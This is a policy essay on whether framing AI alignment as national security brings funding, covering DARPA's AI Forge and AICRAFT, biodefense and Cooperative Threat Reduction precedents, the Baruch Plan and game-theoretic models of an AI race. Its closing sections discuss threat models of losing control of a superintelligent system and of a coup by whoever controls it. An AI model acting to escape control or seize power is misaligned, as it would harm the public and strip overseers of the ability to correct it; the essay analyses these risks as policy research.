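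Advocates often make comparisons like this, which are misleading if the larger number is a request that Congress has mostly ignored. One percent of the $1 billion in the House committee's bill is $10 million, a little over a quarter of the Alignment Project's funding. A drone office also has no particular reason to pay for alignment research.

DARPA is a much more plausible source. It could pay for a program the size of the Alignment Project every year with less than 1% of its 2026 budget. The $717 million increase that the President requested for DARPA in 2027 would cover almost twenty such programs. Even without the drone request, defense money matters to safety research because a small share of DARPA's budget is a large sum by the field's standards.

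### AI Forge

DARPA has started to spend in this area through a program called AI Forge. The program goes back to a single sentence in America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, in which the White House directed DARPA to lead work with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF) on interpretability, AI control (methods for keeping a system within the limits its operators set) and adversarial robustness (a system's ability to keep working properly while someone attacks it). Alignment researchers already work on all three.

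In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. They agreed on the problems that mattered most to national security, and DARPA published them on June 1 as 15 research challenges, five for each of three subjects. It plans to revise the list every six months. *AI Forge*, DARPA's guide for research teams, makes an argument close to Hammond's, that the state has to pay for early work with no immediate commercial payoff. DARPA hopes the companies will then invest in the same problems.

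The same day, DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), invited universities to describe their capabilities by June 22. Matthew Marge, the DARPA program manager in charge, told them to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. Nearly 130 responses arrived. DARPA says they show an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the program, but that is a generous reading, because the universities were only describing what they could do and risked nothing by asking to be considered for money.

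GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page by the company that runs the program's online platform, describes how universities compete for the money. Riverside Research, which administers the competition, sends the call for proposals to the member universities. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge. A governing council then invites some teams to a Pitch Day and picks the winners, and Riverside negotiates their contracts. Projects last 12 months and end with a demonstration to the council. The lead researcher must spend at least 20% of their time on the project and must be a US citizen or permanent resident. DARPA expects new calls about every six months.

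The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead, half the upper figure Marge had mentioned. The program supplies computing power on top of that. No total budget for AI Forge is public. As a rough guide, if the council funded one full-sized project for each of the 15 challenges, twice a year, the awards would total $45 million a year. That would be somewhat more than the whole Alignment Project and about 1% of DARPA's 2026 budget.

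None of this money had visibly reached a researcher by late summer 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan. In August the platform listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes, and neither DARPA nor its partners appear to have announced an award since. That isn't slow for a government program, since DARPA had to agree on a list of challenges with companies and more than a dozen agencies before it could request proposals. But advocates who want the defense establishment to respond quickly to short AI timelines should probably expect a delay this long even when the White House is in favor.

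### AICRAFT

A much smaller DARPA project, AICRAFT (Artificial Intelligence Control Research Amplification & Framework for Talent), reached alignment researchers first. It is a pilot run by Judd Rosenblatt's company, AE Studio, which calls it the first direct engagement between DARPA and the alignment research community.

AE Studio suspects that most alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them, and points out that the United States has far more machine learning engineers than alignment specialists. AICRAFT therefore lends a researcher a team of engineers for a two-week sprint. The researcher spends about two hours a week explaining the idea and reviewing progress, while the engineers put in at least 60 hours. The sprint ends with a report, and the most promising idea may get another three months.

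AE Studio planned to pay six researchers $1,000 each, for a total of $6,000 in stipends. Applications took under ten minutes to fill in and closed on March 27, 2026. The company particularly wanted risky ideas that existing funders and employers would not support. It says success could lead to much larger government investment, a hope that alarmed some alignment researchers.

AE Studio does not appear to have published results from the sprints. Two weeks is long enough to discover that an idea fails or that a small experiment looks promising, but six short experiments could not show much about whether the method works in general. There is also no comparison group, and a researcher who gets a good result with borrowed engineers might have got the same result alone, only later. If DARPA wants to know whether engineers can substitute for scarce specialists, it will need a larger trial, preferably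 one that tracks what similar researchers achieve without the help.

### Where the Manhattan name has sent money

AI Forge and AICRAFT are modest research programs that did not need comparisons with the atomic bomb to get funding. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with such a comparison, and the program has begun to hand out money, so it is a fair test of how much this rhetoric can help fund safety research.

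The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, which aims to advance "energy dominance, discovery science and national security", according to Irving (2026) in *Department of Energy's New AI-for-Science ‘Genesis Mission’ Awards Funding to 5 UT*. A round of awards in July 2026 included five to teams at the University of Texas at Austin. It also included five to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, on subjects from fusion to critical minerals, according to UW–Madison News' *5 projects at UW–Madison aimed at transforming science and energy with AI* (2026). The researchers will use a new platform that combines AI with supercomputers, quantum systems and scientific instruments.

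This money is for using AI, and some of it may be very well spent, since better fusion research is worth having. But the mission treats AI as a tool for other sciences, whereas alignment research studies the AI system itself. Ten awards at two universities don't show everything the mission funds, and a project on, say, the reliability of AI-generated results would be useful to safety researchers too. Still, national security is one of the mission's three stated aims and safety is not. The work on interpretability and control came instead from a line in a policy document.

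Advocates who promote the Manhattan comparison in the hope of funding alignment may mostly be helping other people's programs.

### How fast could the field grow?

If Congress did provide $546 million a year for alignment, it isn't obvious that the field could use it. The best evidence comes from the Alignment Project, which recently invited proposals from around the world and published the outcome.

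More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The assessors judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team, asked 101 applicants for full proposals, and funded 60. If all of the £27 million went to those 60, the average grant would be £450,000, or about $600,000. The true average may be lower, since some of the money could be for later rounds. At $600,000 each, funding the entire shortlist would have cost about $61 million. A budget of $546 million would pay for 900 grants, which is probably more than the total number of applications.

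So a fund somewhat less than twice as large could have supported every proposal that reached the second stage. A fund fifteen times as large would have had to lower its standards, attract many more applicants or give much bigger grants. Lower standards are the obvious danger. The number of applicants would surely grow somewhat, since more funding attracts more applications, and 800 applications to a fairly new program suggests that many more would come.

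American defense money would reach a narrower group. The Alignment Project took applications from 42 countries, but AI Forge accepts only American universities and military academies, and restricts who can lead a project. A British or Canadian alignment group could not apply as the lead institution. AI Forge's 129 members include major AI research universities such as MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, as well as the University of Kansas Medical Center Research Institute. Membership is a poor indication of how many people at each institution are ready to work on interpretability or control next year.

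People from neighboring fields could fill part of the gap. The Alignment Project's grantees include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who want to apply the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Established researchers can start sooner than new doctoral students, and they bring methods the field lacks. But someone has to judge whether their projects bear on alignment, and the specialists best able to do so are already scarce.

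Hiring engineers might also help the field grow quickly, if AE Studio is right that alignment researchers have a backlog of good ideas. Money could then buy progress almost immediately, because companies that employ machine learning engineers are easy to find and pay. It isn't yet clear from published work whether AE Studio is right. Even if it is, this growth would be limited, because the backlog is finite and the same few researchers would have to replenish it.

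Computing power is the easiest thing to buy. Three training runs at Hammond's upper estimate for GPT-4, $200 million each, would more than exhaust the $546 million without adding any researchers. Whether this counts as absorbing the money depends on what people learn from the models. It could be an excellent use of the money if a few dozen researchers finally get full access to large systems, but it will achieve little, however large the budget looks, if the models sit in a secure data center with hardly anyone cleared to study them.

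The government's capacity to spend also matters. DARPA's HACMS program cost about $18 million a year. To spend $546 million a year on programs of that size, DARPA would have to run about thirty at once, each with a manager who understood the subject well enough to drop approaches that weren't working. The Pentagon struggles to spend sudden increases even on things it has bought for decades. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, it had committed only half of the money from the 2025 reconciliation act almost a year after Congress passed it.

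The committee concluded that one-time funding cannot by itself build up munitions production or the other capacities it cares about. Manufacturers won't expand a factory for an order that may not be repeated. Universities have a similar problem because a doctoral student needs support for several years and a new professor needs it for longer. AI Forge's twelve-month projects suit teams that already have the right people, but are poorly suited to training new ones unless universities trust that another award will follow.

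Judging by these figures, the field could use a few tens of millions of dollars more almost immediately, and could probably grow from there over several years if funders made commitments and kept them. Hundreds of millions in the first year would go mostly to computing power or weaker proposals. These are guesses based on one grant round and a handful of programs, and a well-designed large program might do better. If they are right, defense funding wouldn't need to start with a budget the size of the Manhattan Project's. DARPA could provide about as much as the field is ready for without a special act of Congress.

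### Does the security framing move legislators?

Larger and longer-lasting sums would have to come from Congress, where the national security framing is supposed to help. A good test would be to send congressional offices the same request for alignment funding in two versions, one about foreign threats and one about accidents, and compare the responses. The budget record is a poor substitute because almost every request in it mixes several arguments. AI Forge also provides little evidence, since it began with the White House and DARPA rather than Congress.

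CAISI's budget is probably the most useful case. When the House members asked for full funding of NIST's AI work, they wrote that it was "critically important to maintaining the United States’ edge". Gates and Szakal, who argue for raising CAISI's budget to $28 million, first list faster innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors, then tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats and the study of advanced Chinese models. They do not list loss of control. People who want money for CAISI evidently believe that arguments about competition and security will persuade Congress. They may know their audience, but their belief is not evidence that the arguments work.

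There are early signs of support for giving CAISI more money. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, at a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). That is ten times CAISI's 2026 budget and well within the running costs proposed for CAISI+. The draft also contains a disputed provision on preempting, or overriding, state laws, and opposition to it could defeat the whole bill. Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

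Many legislators already accept that AI is a matter of national security, but most of them seem to have concluded that the country needs more drones. Congress has appropriated $10 million for CAISI, while the House committee's bill has a hundred times as much for DAWG and the Senate committee has proposed adding three hundred times as much.

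## What happened when earlier dangers were funded as security threats?

Congress has sometimes paid for protection on the scale that AI safety advocates hope for. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress raised spending on civilian biodefense about eighteenfold in four years. In 1991, it let the Pentagon use defense money to destroy Soviet weapons. In both cases, legislators could describe the danger as a threat to Americans. In 1946, the United States described the atomic bomb as a threat to everyone and proposed international control of atomic energy, but the plan failed.

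### Biodefense after the anthrax letters

The federal government spent $414 million on civilian biodefense in fiscal year 2001 and about $7.6 billion in 2005. A third of the 2005 figure was a one-time sum for buying drugs, but even without it, spending grew roughly twelvefold. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, biodefense research grew from $53 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2004. The White House (2004) called this the largest increase for any initiative in NIH's history. The same thirtyfold growth would take CAISI's budget from $10 million to about $300 million a year.

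Much of the money had other uses too. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, counted $78.8 billion in civilian biodefense budgets from 2001 through the 2014 request. Of that, $13.9 billion was for programs concerned solely with deliberate attacks. The other $64.9 billion was for programs with additional purposes, such as basic research on infectious disease and helping hospitals prepare for a sudden rush of patients, and for some of these programs biodefense was a secondary goal. The security label therefore brought in money for public health work that was worth doing anyway, which is roughly what advocates want it to do for alignment.

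Congress created Project BioShield in 2004 because drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for anthrax or smallpox that nobody would buy until there was an attack. The government promised to buy them, and Congress appropriated $5.6 billion in advance for use over ten years, which gave companies more certainty than annual budgets could. The government could spend the money on a danger only after the Department of Homeland Security found that the danger posed a "material threat" to the American population, as *Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax* explains.

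BioShield added 11 products to the national emergency stockpile, according to *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, which calls the program's success a matter of considerable debate. The anthrax drugs help explain why. *Questionable Efficacy of Therapeutic Antibodies in the Treatment of Anthrax* estimates that the government spent several hundred million dollars stockpiling three antitoxins, and doubts how well they work. Inhaled anthrax is very rare and nobody can ethically infect volunteers, so regulators had to rely on animal studies. Research on AI catastrophes has a similar problem because tests must use stand-ins for the real event, and a government eager to stockpile a product may accept weak evidence that it works.

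Research on dangerous pathogens also needed more laboratories. American labs work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL). Level 3 is for work such as higher-risk experiments with the anthrax bacterium, and level 4 is for pathogens such as Ebola. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), an audit for Congress, found that the number of BSL-3 labs registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to handle pathogens on a government watch list rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. Some of the early growth may be existing labs registering, because the registration rules took full effect only in November 2003. Nobody knew the total number of BSL-3 labs, because labs without listed pathogens didn't have to register.

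Some of this spending was clearly useful. In 1998 only 12 of the 38 states that answered a survey had a public health lab at level 3, and by 2009 all 50 states did. But the agencies that paid for the building boom each decided separately what they needed. Seven years after the attacks, GAO could not find a government-wide estimate of how many labs the country should have, and no agency was responsible for assessing the labs' combined risk.

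Oversight hardly grew. The CDC office that inspected the registered labs had 25 inspectors in 2004 and 28 in 2008, on a slightly smaller budget, while the number of BSL-3 labs per inspector rose from about 17 to 49. GAO found no evaluation of how this heavier load affected the quality of inspections. In 2014, after safety lapses at the CDC's own labs, GAO described oversight as fragmented and self-policing, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. Thirteen years after the letters, no federal body was in charge of planning for these labs.

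The expansion looks stranger because a government biodefense researcher probably sent the letters. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, who worked at the Army's biodefense institute in Maryland, mailed them alone. Investigators traced the spores to a batch that Ivins had made and kept there. In discussing his motive, the department notes that his life's work "appeared destined for failure, absent an unexpected event". Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could seek an indictment, so no court tested the case. A National Academy of Sciences committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

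If the department is right, someone who worked in biodefense carried out the attack that started the biodefense boom. The boom then put more people in Ivins's position. The number with CDC approval to work with listed pathogens, or to support the labs that did, rose from 8,335 in 2004 to 10,365 in 2008. Hammond's plan to train dangerous models in government facilities would create the same kind of insider risk.

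Other microbiologists complained that biodefense was drawing money and people away from their work. More than 750 researchers signed an open letter to the NIH director in early 2005. The letter compared grants the infectious disease institute made in 1996–2000 with those it had made since 2001. Grants that mentioned priority bioweapons agents had risen from 33 to 497, while grants on other disease-causing microbes had fallen by 27% and grants on the model microbes of basic research by 41%. The later period was shorter, which explains part of both declines, though probably not all of the 41%. Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, argued that biodefense research would also help against natural diseases.

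Later epidemics gave Fauci's view some support. In 2006 Congress set up the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to prepare for emergencies "whether deliberate, accidental, or natural". According to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*, BARDA awarded $959 million for antibiotics between 2010 and 2019. It also supported an Ebola vaccine and helped pay for the development of Moderna's Covid vaccine. The Covid money was mostly new emergency funding, so the older program contributed an agency that already knew how to contract for vaccines quickly. When mpox spread in 2022, the United States used a vaccine it had helped develop against smallpox, although it had let millions of earlier doses expire. The national stockpile was far less ready for Covid, because the government had never properly replaced the masks it handed out during the 2009 flu pandemic.

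Total civilian biodefense funding also lasted, staying between $5.4 billion and $5.9 billion in most years from 2006 to 2013 by Sell and Watson's count. DARPA's biological warfare defense program received $773 million in total over 2001–2005 and only $19 million in 2013. DARPA's managers leave after a few years, which makes the agency good at starting a field, but the health department kept biodefense going.

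*Avoiding the Plague*, a study by the Washington defense think tank CSBA, found signs of significant waste in the first rush of biodefense spending but concluded that another $1–5 billion a year might still be useful. That seems fair. Biodefense resembles AI in that the research is dual use and the money arrived faster than anyone could plan for it. The biggest difference is that the government was the main customer for biodefense drugs and paid for many of the labs, so it could have made better oversight a condition of the money. A defense program for AI safety could set conditions for its own grantees, but private companies would keep building advanced AI regardless.

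### Paying to dismantle a rival's weapons

Very little of the biodefense money went to preventing anyone from making biological weapons. FAS's *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* reports an analysis by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which put the share at 2% of more than $36 billion. Sell and Watson's figures for 2001–2014 are similar. The Pentagon's programs for preventing the spread of biological weapons, some of which found peaceful research for former weapons scientists, accounted for about $1.9 billion, or 2.4% of the total.

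Most of that work was part of Cooperative Threat Reduction, which began with nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union started to break up in 1991, it had around 30,000 of them, spread across several republics, and was running out of money to pay the people who guarded them. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, proposed that the United States help secure and destroy the weapons.

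Earlier that autumn, Nunn and Representative Les Aspin had proposed letting the Pentagon spend up to $1 billion on aid to the Soviet Union, much of it humanitarian. They withdrew the proposal when colleagues objected to foreign aid during a recession. Nunn and Lugar then focused on the weapons, and Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who later became secretary of defense, briefed senators on how the Soviet collapse could let warheads go astray. The Senate approved the new version 86 to 8.

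William Perry, who ran the program as defense secretary, called it "defense by other means". Several features made the program easier to accept. The first year's money, up to $400 million, came out of the existing defense budget. The law encouraged the use of American technology and technicians, which meant contracts for American companies. The President had to certify that each recipient was committed to, among other things, putting its own resources into dismantling weapons and not reusing the nuclear material in new ones.

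The 1991 votes are better evidence that framing affects how legislators vote than anything in CAISI's budget. Congress rejected aid to the Soviet Union as charity, then approved it within a few weeks as a defense measure. The second proposal was also smaller and paid for something different, and the Soviet Union was collapsing faster every week, so the votes don't isolate the effect of framing. But few senators would have voted for the second proposal if Nunn and Lugar had presented it as charity.

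The program cost a little over $8 billion in its first two decades, about a tenth of what civilian biodefense cost in fourteen years. By 2013 the Pentagon had counted over 900 intercontinental missiles destroyed and more than 7,600 strategic warheads deactivated, which meant only that they had been taken off their missiles. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996. In 1994 an American team removed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for perhaps two dozen bombs, from a poorly guarded site in Kazakhstan. Russia dismantled the warheads itself, and some of the weapons would have left service under arms control treaties anyway.

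Some of the money was wasted. The Pentagon spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of Russian rocket fuel, but Russia had already used the fuel for space launches. Critics in Congress also argued that American aid freed Russian money for new weapons, a claim that is hard to disprove when budgets are secret. As relations soured, Russia refused to renew the main agreement in 2012 and ended most of the remaining nuclear security work in 2014.

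The nearest equivalent for AI would be for the Pentagon to help Chinese developers protect their model weights or prevent loss of control. The justification would be that an accident in China could harm Americans, which CNAS has already argued. But the resemblance is limited. Russia was nearly bankrupt, wanted the help and had more weapons than it could look after, whereas Chinese companies have no surplus of dangerous models to get rid of. Congress could also measure results in Russia by counting missiles. A defense committee that paid for better alignment at a Chinese laboratory would have little to show voters, and it might have made a competitor's product more useful.

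### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, published a plan to prevent an atomic arms race. Its advisers, chaired by David Lilienthal and including J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous stage of production, leaving only the safe work to individual countries. The plan named no punishments, but if a government seized a plant, the others would know at once and have time to respond before it could build a bomb.

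President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch toughened it. He wanted violators to face certain punishment that neither the Soviet Union nor any other permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then discuss controls, with the veto intact.

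Under either sequence, one side would have taken most of the risk. Baruch's would have opened Soviet territory to foreign inspectors and stopped Soviet bomb work while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have given up their one great advantage in return for a promise. Hatz describes a strand of AI governance research which holds that proposals must address states' strategic interests as well as manage risks, and the Baruch Plan is a good example of what happens when a proposal only manages risks.

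The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946 without waiting for an answer. In August, Truman signed a law that restricted atomic information so tightly that even Britain, a wartime partner, lost access. That December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council, where the Soviet veto still applied, never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

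After attempts at international control failed, the United States funded its nuclear buildup as national defense. The Brookings Institution estimates that the country spent about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars on nuclear weapons and related programs between 1940 and 1996. Its arsenal peaked in the 1960s at more than 31,000 warheads. The harms included contaminated land, illness among test-site residents and uranium miners, and several false alarms that might have led to war. Defenders of the arsenal credit it with preventing another war between great powers. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article on the history of the bomb, argues that this apparent benefit helps trap governments, because they will keep relying on deterrence if it seems to make major wars rarer, even though that reliance will end in catastrophe in the long run.

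*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of the article, says that Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control of the bomb and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's survival. By the time the danger was widely recognized, institutions had formed around the weapons and made them hard to give up. The summary suggests that AI may follow the same course. People disagree about its dangers now, and a large military AI program would employ many people with reasons to keep it going.

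The 1946 plan has limits as a model for controlling AI, though. A control authority could hope to find uranium mines and enrichment plants. The closest equivalents for AI are advanced chips and data centers, but a finished model can be copied in minutes. One government also had a monopoly on the technology in 1946 and could at least offer to give it up, whereas several companies in two rival countries now hold the most capable AI models.

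### Sears on threats to humanity

Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to act on dangers to all of humankind. *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)* lists three detailed cases in his dissertation: the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1968–1972, and AI since 2014. He covered others more briefly, including nuclear proliferation, nuclear winter, the ozone hole, global warming and the loss of biodiversity.

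Sears counted a case as a failed macrosecuritization if someone with a reasonable claim to authority had called the danger a threat to humanity's survival and proposed extraordinary action, but states did not respond strongly enough to reduce or remove the danger. In each case he looked for a narrative that the great powers should protect humanity, which favored mutual restraint, and a competing narrative that each government should protect its own nation, which favored military strength and staying ahead. He found that when the national narrative won, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat", and macrosecuritization failed. Critics of Aschenbrenner's essay have since cited this finding against him.

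Sears thought the winning narrative depended on the stability of the distribution of power, the influence and interests of the domestic actors making the case, and the beliefs of political leaders. So he didn't claim that words alone decide the outcome.

Sears's choice of cases still makes the finding hard to generalize. He studied dangers that someone had already tried to present as threats to humanity, so he left out those that governments handled through routine cooperation. The AI case was also unfinished. Among the shorter cases, the ozone hole is the clearest success, but the chemicals that caused it had little military value, unlike a bomb, which gives its owner power over others, and industry could find substitutes for them. A technology's usefulness as a weapon might explain both why leaders talk about it in national terms and why they refuse to give it up. If so, the narrative matters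 less than Sears's account suggests.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) say that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has failed so far, whereas Sears counts some cases, such as nuclear non-proliferation, as partial successes. They also criticize scholars for neglecting failed cases and explaining them one at a time. Uchaev and Kvartalnov try to explain the failures by looking at how people think about time, since calling something an existential threat implies that humanity's time could run out.

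Biological weapons are the most awkward case. President Nixon ended the American offensive program in 1969, largely because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for germs and didn't want poorer enemies to have a cheap substitute. He was acting in American interests, but the result was also good for humanity. The 1972 convention then banned the whole class of weapons during the Cold War, which looks like a victory for humanity over national rivalry. But the Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own program, with no inspectors there to find it, so the danger had arguably grown despite the treaty. It would also be circular for a researcher to decide which narrative won partly by looking at what states did, and then use that narrative to explain their actions.

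The causation may also run the other way, with rivalry producing the national framing. Stalin ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. By the spring of 1946 Canada had exposed a Soviet spy ring and Churchill had given his "iron curtain" speech. Leaders who already distrusted each other would naturally see the bomb as a matter of national survival, and better wording from Baruch probably wouldn't have changed Stalin's mind. *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival* (2025), a conference paper on the war in Ukraine, similarly describes great-power competition as an obstacle to treating humanity's survival as the goal of security policy.

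Cooperative Threat Reduction offers a rough test of the two explanations. Nunn and Lugar framed Soviet weapons as a threat to Americans, yet two decades of cooperation followed because the Soviet Union was collapsing and Russia wanted help. A simple reading of Sears would have predicted competition. When Russia began to withdraw from the program in 2012, Washington's national reasons for it were roughly the same, but the rivalry had returned. This is only one program, and money and Russian pride also mattered, but it suggests that rivalry affects cooperation more than national framing does.

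Framing probably matters more inside a country than between countries. It helped Nunn and Lugar win votes, and the Canadian spy scandal helped those who wanted a stricter atomic secrecy law. An advocate who presents AI as a national threat is therefore unlikely to create a rivalry with China, but may well strengthen the officials and companies who benefit from that rivalry.

Appealing to humanity's security instead of a nation's does not reliably avoid these problems. Sears argued in 2020 for "existential security", a policy framework that puts humankind's survival first. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, reply that the concept of security developed around sovereign states, so using it may bring in state practices such as emergency powers and suspicion of outsiders. They also warn that a powerful state could pursue its own interests in humanity's name. Soviet officials said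 much the same about Baruch, who asked other countries to accept inspection for the sake of the world while the United States kept its bombs.

Relations between the United States and China today look more like US-Soviet relations in 1946 than in 1991. An American program that paid only for safety research at home could still go ahead, as biodefense did. A program that needed China's cooperation would have to offer China something it wants, and American officials get little practice at working out what that might be when they treat AI safety as a matter of national security.

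## Does the national security case for safety speed up an AI race?

To persuade a defense official that advanced AI could overpower the people who build it, an advocate has to explain how powerful it might become. The official then hears that the technology is valuable as well as dangerous. The official could respond by funding alignment research, or by trying to make sure the United States gets the technology before China does, which would leave less time for the research.

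Critics of the security framing expect officials who believe that AI will decide the balance of power to fund faster development and try to slow rivals down. The rivals would see the spending but not the reasons for it, and a data center for testing dangerous models looks much like one for building weapons. So the rivals would speed up too, and American officials would take this as proof that they were right to worry. By then, officials would see any precaution as a delay, and even a three-month pause to study an ambiguous test result would look like a chance for China to catch up.

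*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's capability counting for more as the rivalry grows. Safety work that slows a country down therefore makes it less secure immediately, while the harm from misalignment comes later. In the model, both countries end up cutting safety to the minimum. But the formula leaves out the harm from misalignment, so the model's governments couldn't respond to the danger even if they understood it. Advocates of the security framing are counting on real governments to respond if they understand the danger.

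### What a lead is worth

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the problem. Each team in the model has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

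A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the runner-up's expected payoff is s(1 − e). If the runner-up instead cuts its own safety to just below s − Δ, it overtakes the leader. Its own success is worth 1, so its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. The two options are equally good when s(1 − e) = s − Δ, or s = Δ/e. If the leader's safety is higher than that, the runner-up gains by undercutting it. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

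With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%. If enmity rises to 0.8 while the lead and the technology stay the same, safety falls to 0.5 and the risk rises to 50%. The runner-up is more afraid of losing and will accept more danger to avoid it, so the leader has to drop precautions to stay ahead. A campaign that teaches each country to see the other's success as a catastrophe would raise enmity.

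The model also provides the best argument for a strong lead. At an enmity of 0.5, raising the lead from 0.4 to 0.5 gives full safety and removes the risk in the model. Aschenbrenner makes essentially the same argument for a government project that gets well ahead of China and uses part of its lead to work on safety.

The weak point is that the teams start with their leads, whereas a country has to build its lead while its rival watches. If that effort raised the lead to 0.5 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, safety would fall from 0.8 to about 0.63 and the risk would rise from 20% to almost 38%.

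A security program would also change the number of teams in the model and what those teams know. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 0.5, the average risk is about 42% with two teams and 67% with five. Merging American companies into one project, as Aschenbrenner expects, might therefore reduce the risk. Under the same conditions, two teams choose full safety if neither knows its own capability or the other's. The average risk rises to about 42% if they know how close the contest is, so using intelligence agencies to track the progress of Chinese laboratories could make the race more dangerous.

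These results come from a very simple contest. The teams choose once, precautions always slow a team down, a rival's victory is never worse than a disaster, and nobody can pause or sign an agreement.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop some of these restrictions. In their model, two states each decide whether to pause or race. A state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, and the harm can exceed the value of winning. By their formulas, two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, both race if they think the harm from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If they think it would be more than about 8.9 times that value, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each pauses only if it expects the other to.

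A lead has a mixed effect in this version. Take a leader with an 88% chance of winning an even-handed contest, and suppose both states consider a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader's best choice is to pause, and the laggard's is to race. The overall risk of catastrophe is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced, but the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. A leader has room to be careful, as Aschenbrenner says, but a security official would have to accept a much greater chance of defeat.

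*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who are behind are more tempted to cut corners. Its game also shows how sensible choices can lead to a bad outcome. Unsafe development earns more points in every round. Over the whole game, two players who always choose safety expect 59 points each, while two who never do expect 68 points each, multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13%, the two unsafe players would both have done better by choosing safety.

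### The Manhattan Trap

The case for racing assumes that the winner gets something worth the risk. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that assumption and argues that it makes racing a mistake. The paper takes two premises from people who want to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. One is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The other is that states are rational, care most about their own survival, and understand how superintelligence would change the balance of power.

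A rival that believed all this would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman can think of only three ways for the United States to avoid that risk. Its rivals might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have nobody to race. It might keep the project secret, but the construction and electricity involved would make that difficult. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, but such a close race would leave no time for safety. If a rival's spies can steal the model, the American lead disappears, and if they can't, an attack becomes more tempting.

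The next danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that the military premise makes it both worse and more probable. A system that could defeat every army on Earth would be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. A state would probably gain such an advantage only through a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could keep up with or interrupt gradual progress, and a sudden jump would leave very little time to develop new methods of control.

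The last danger arises if the project succeeds, because whoever controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, and could carry out a coup. Courts and elections might not be able to restrain them, so the race could undermine the liberal democracy that its advocates usually want to protect from authoritarian rule.

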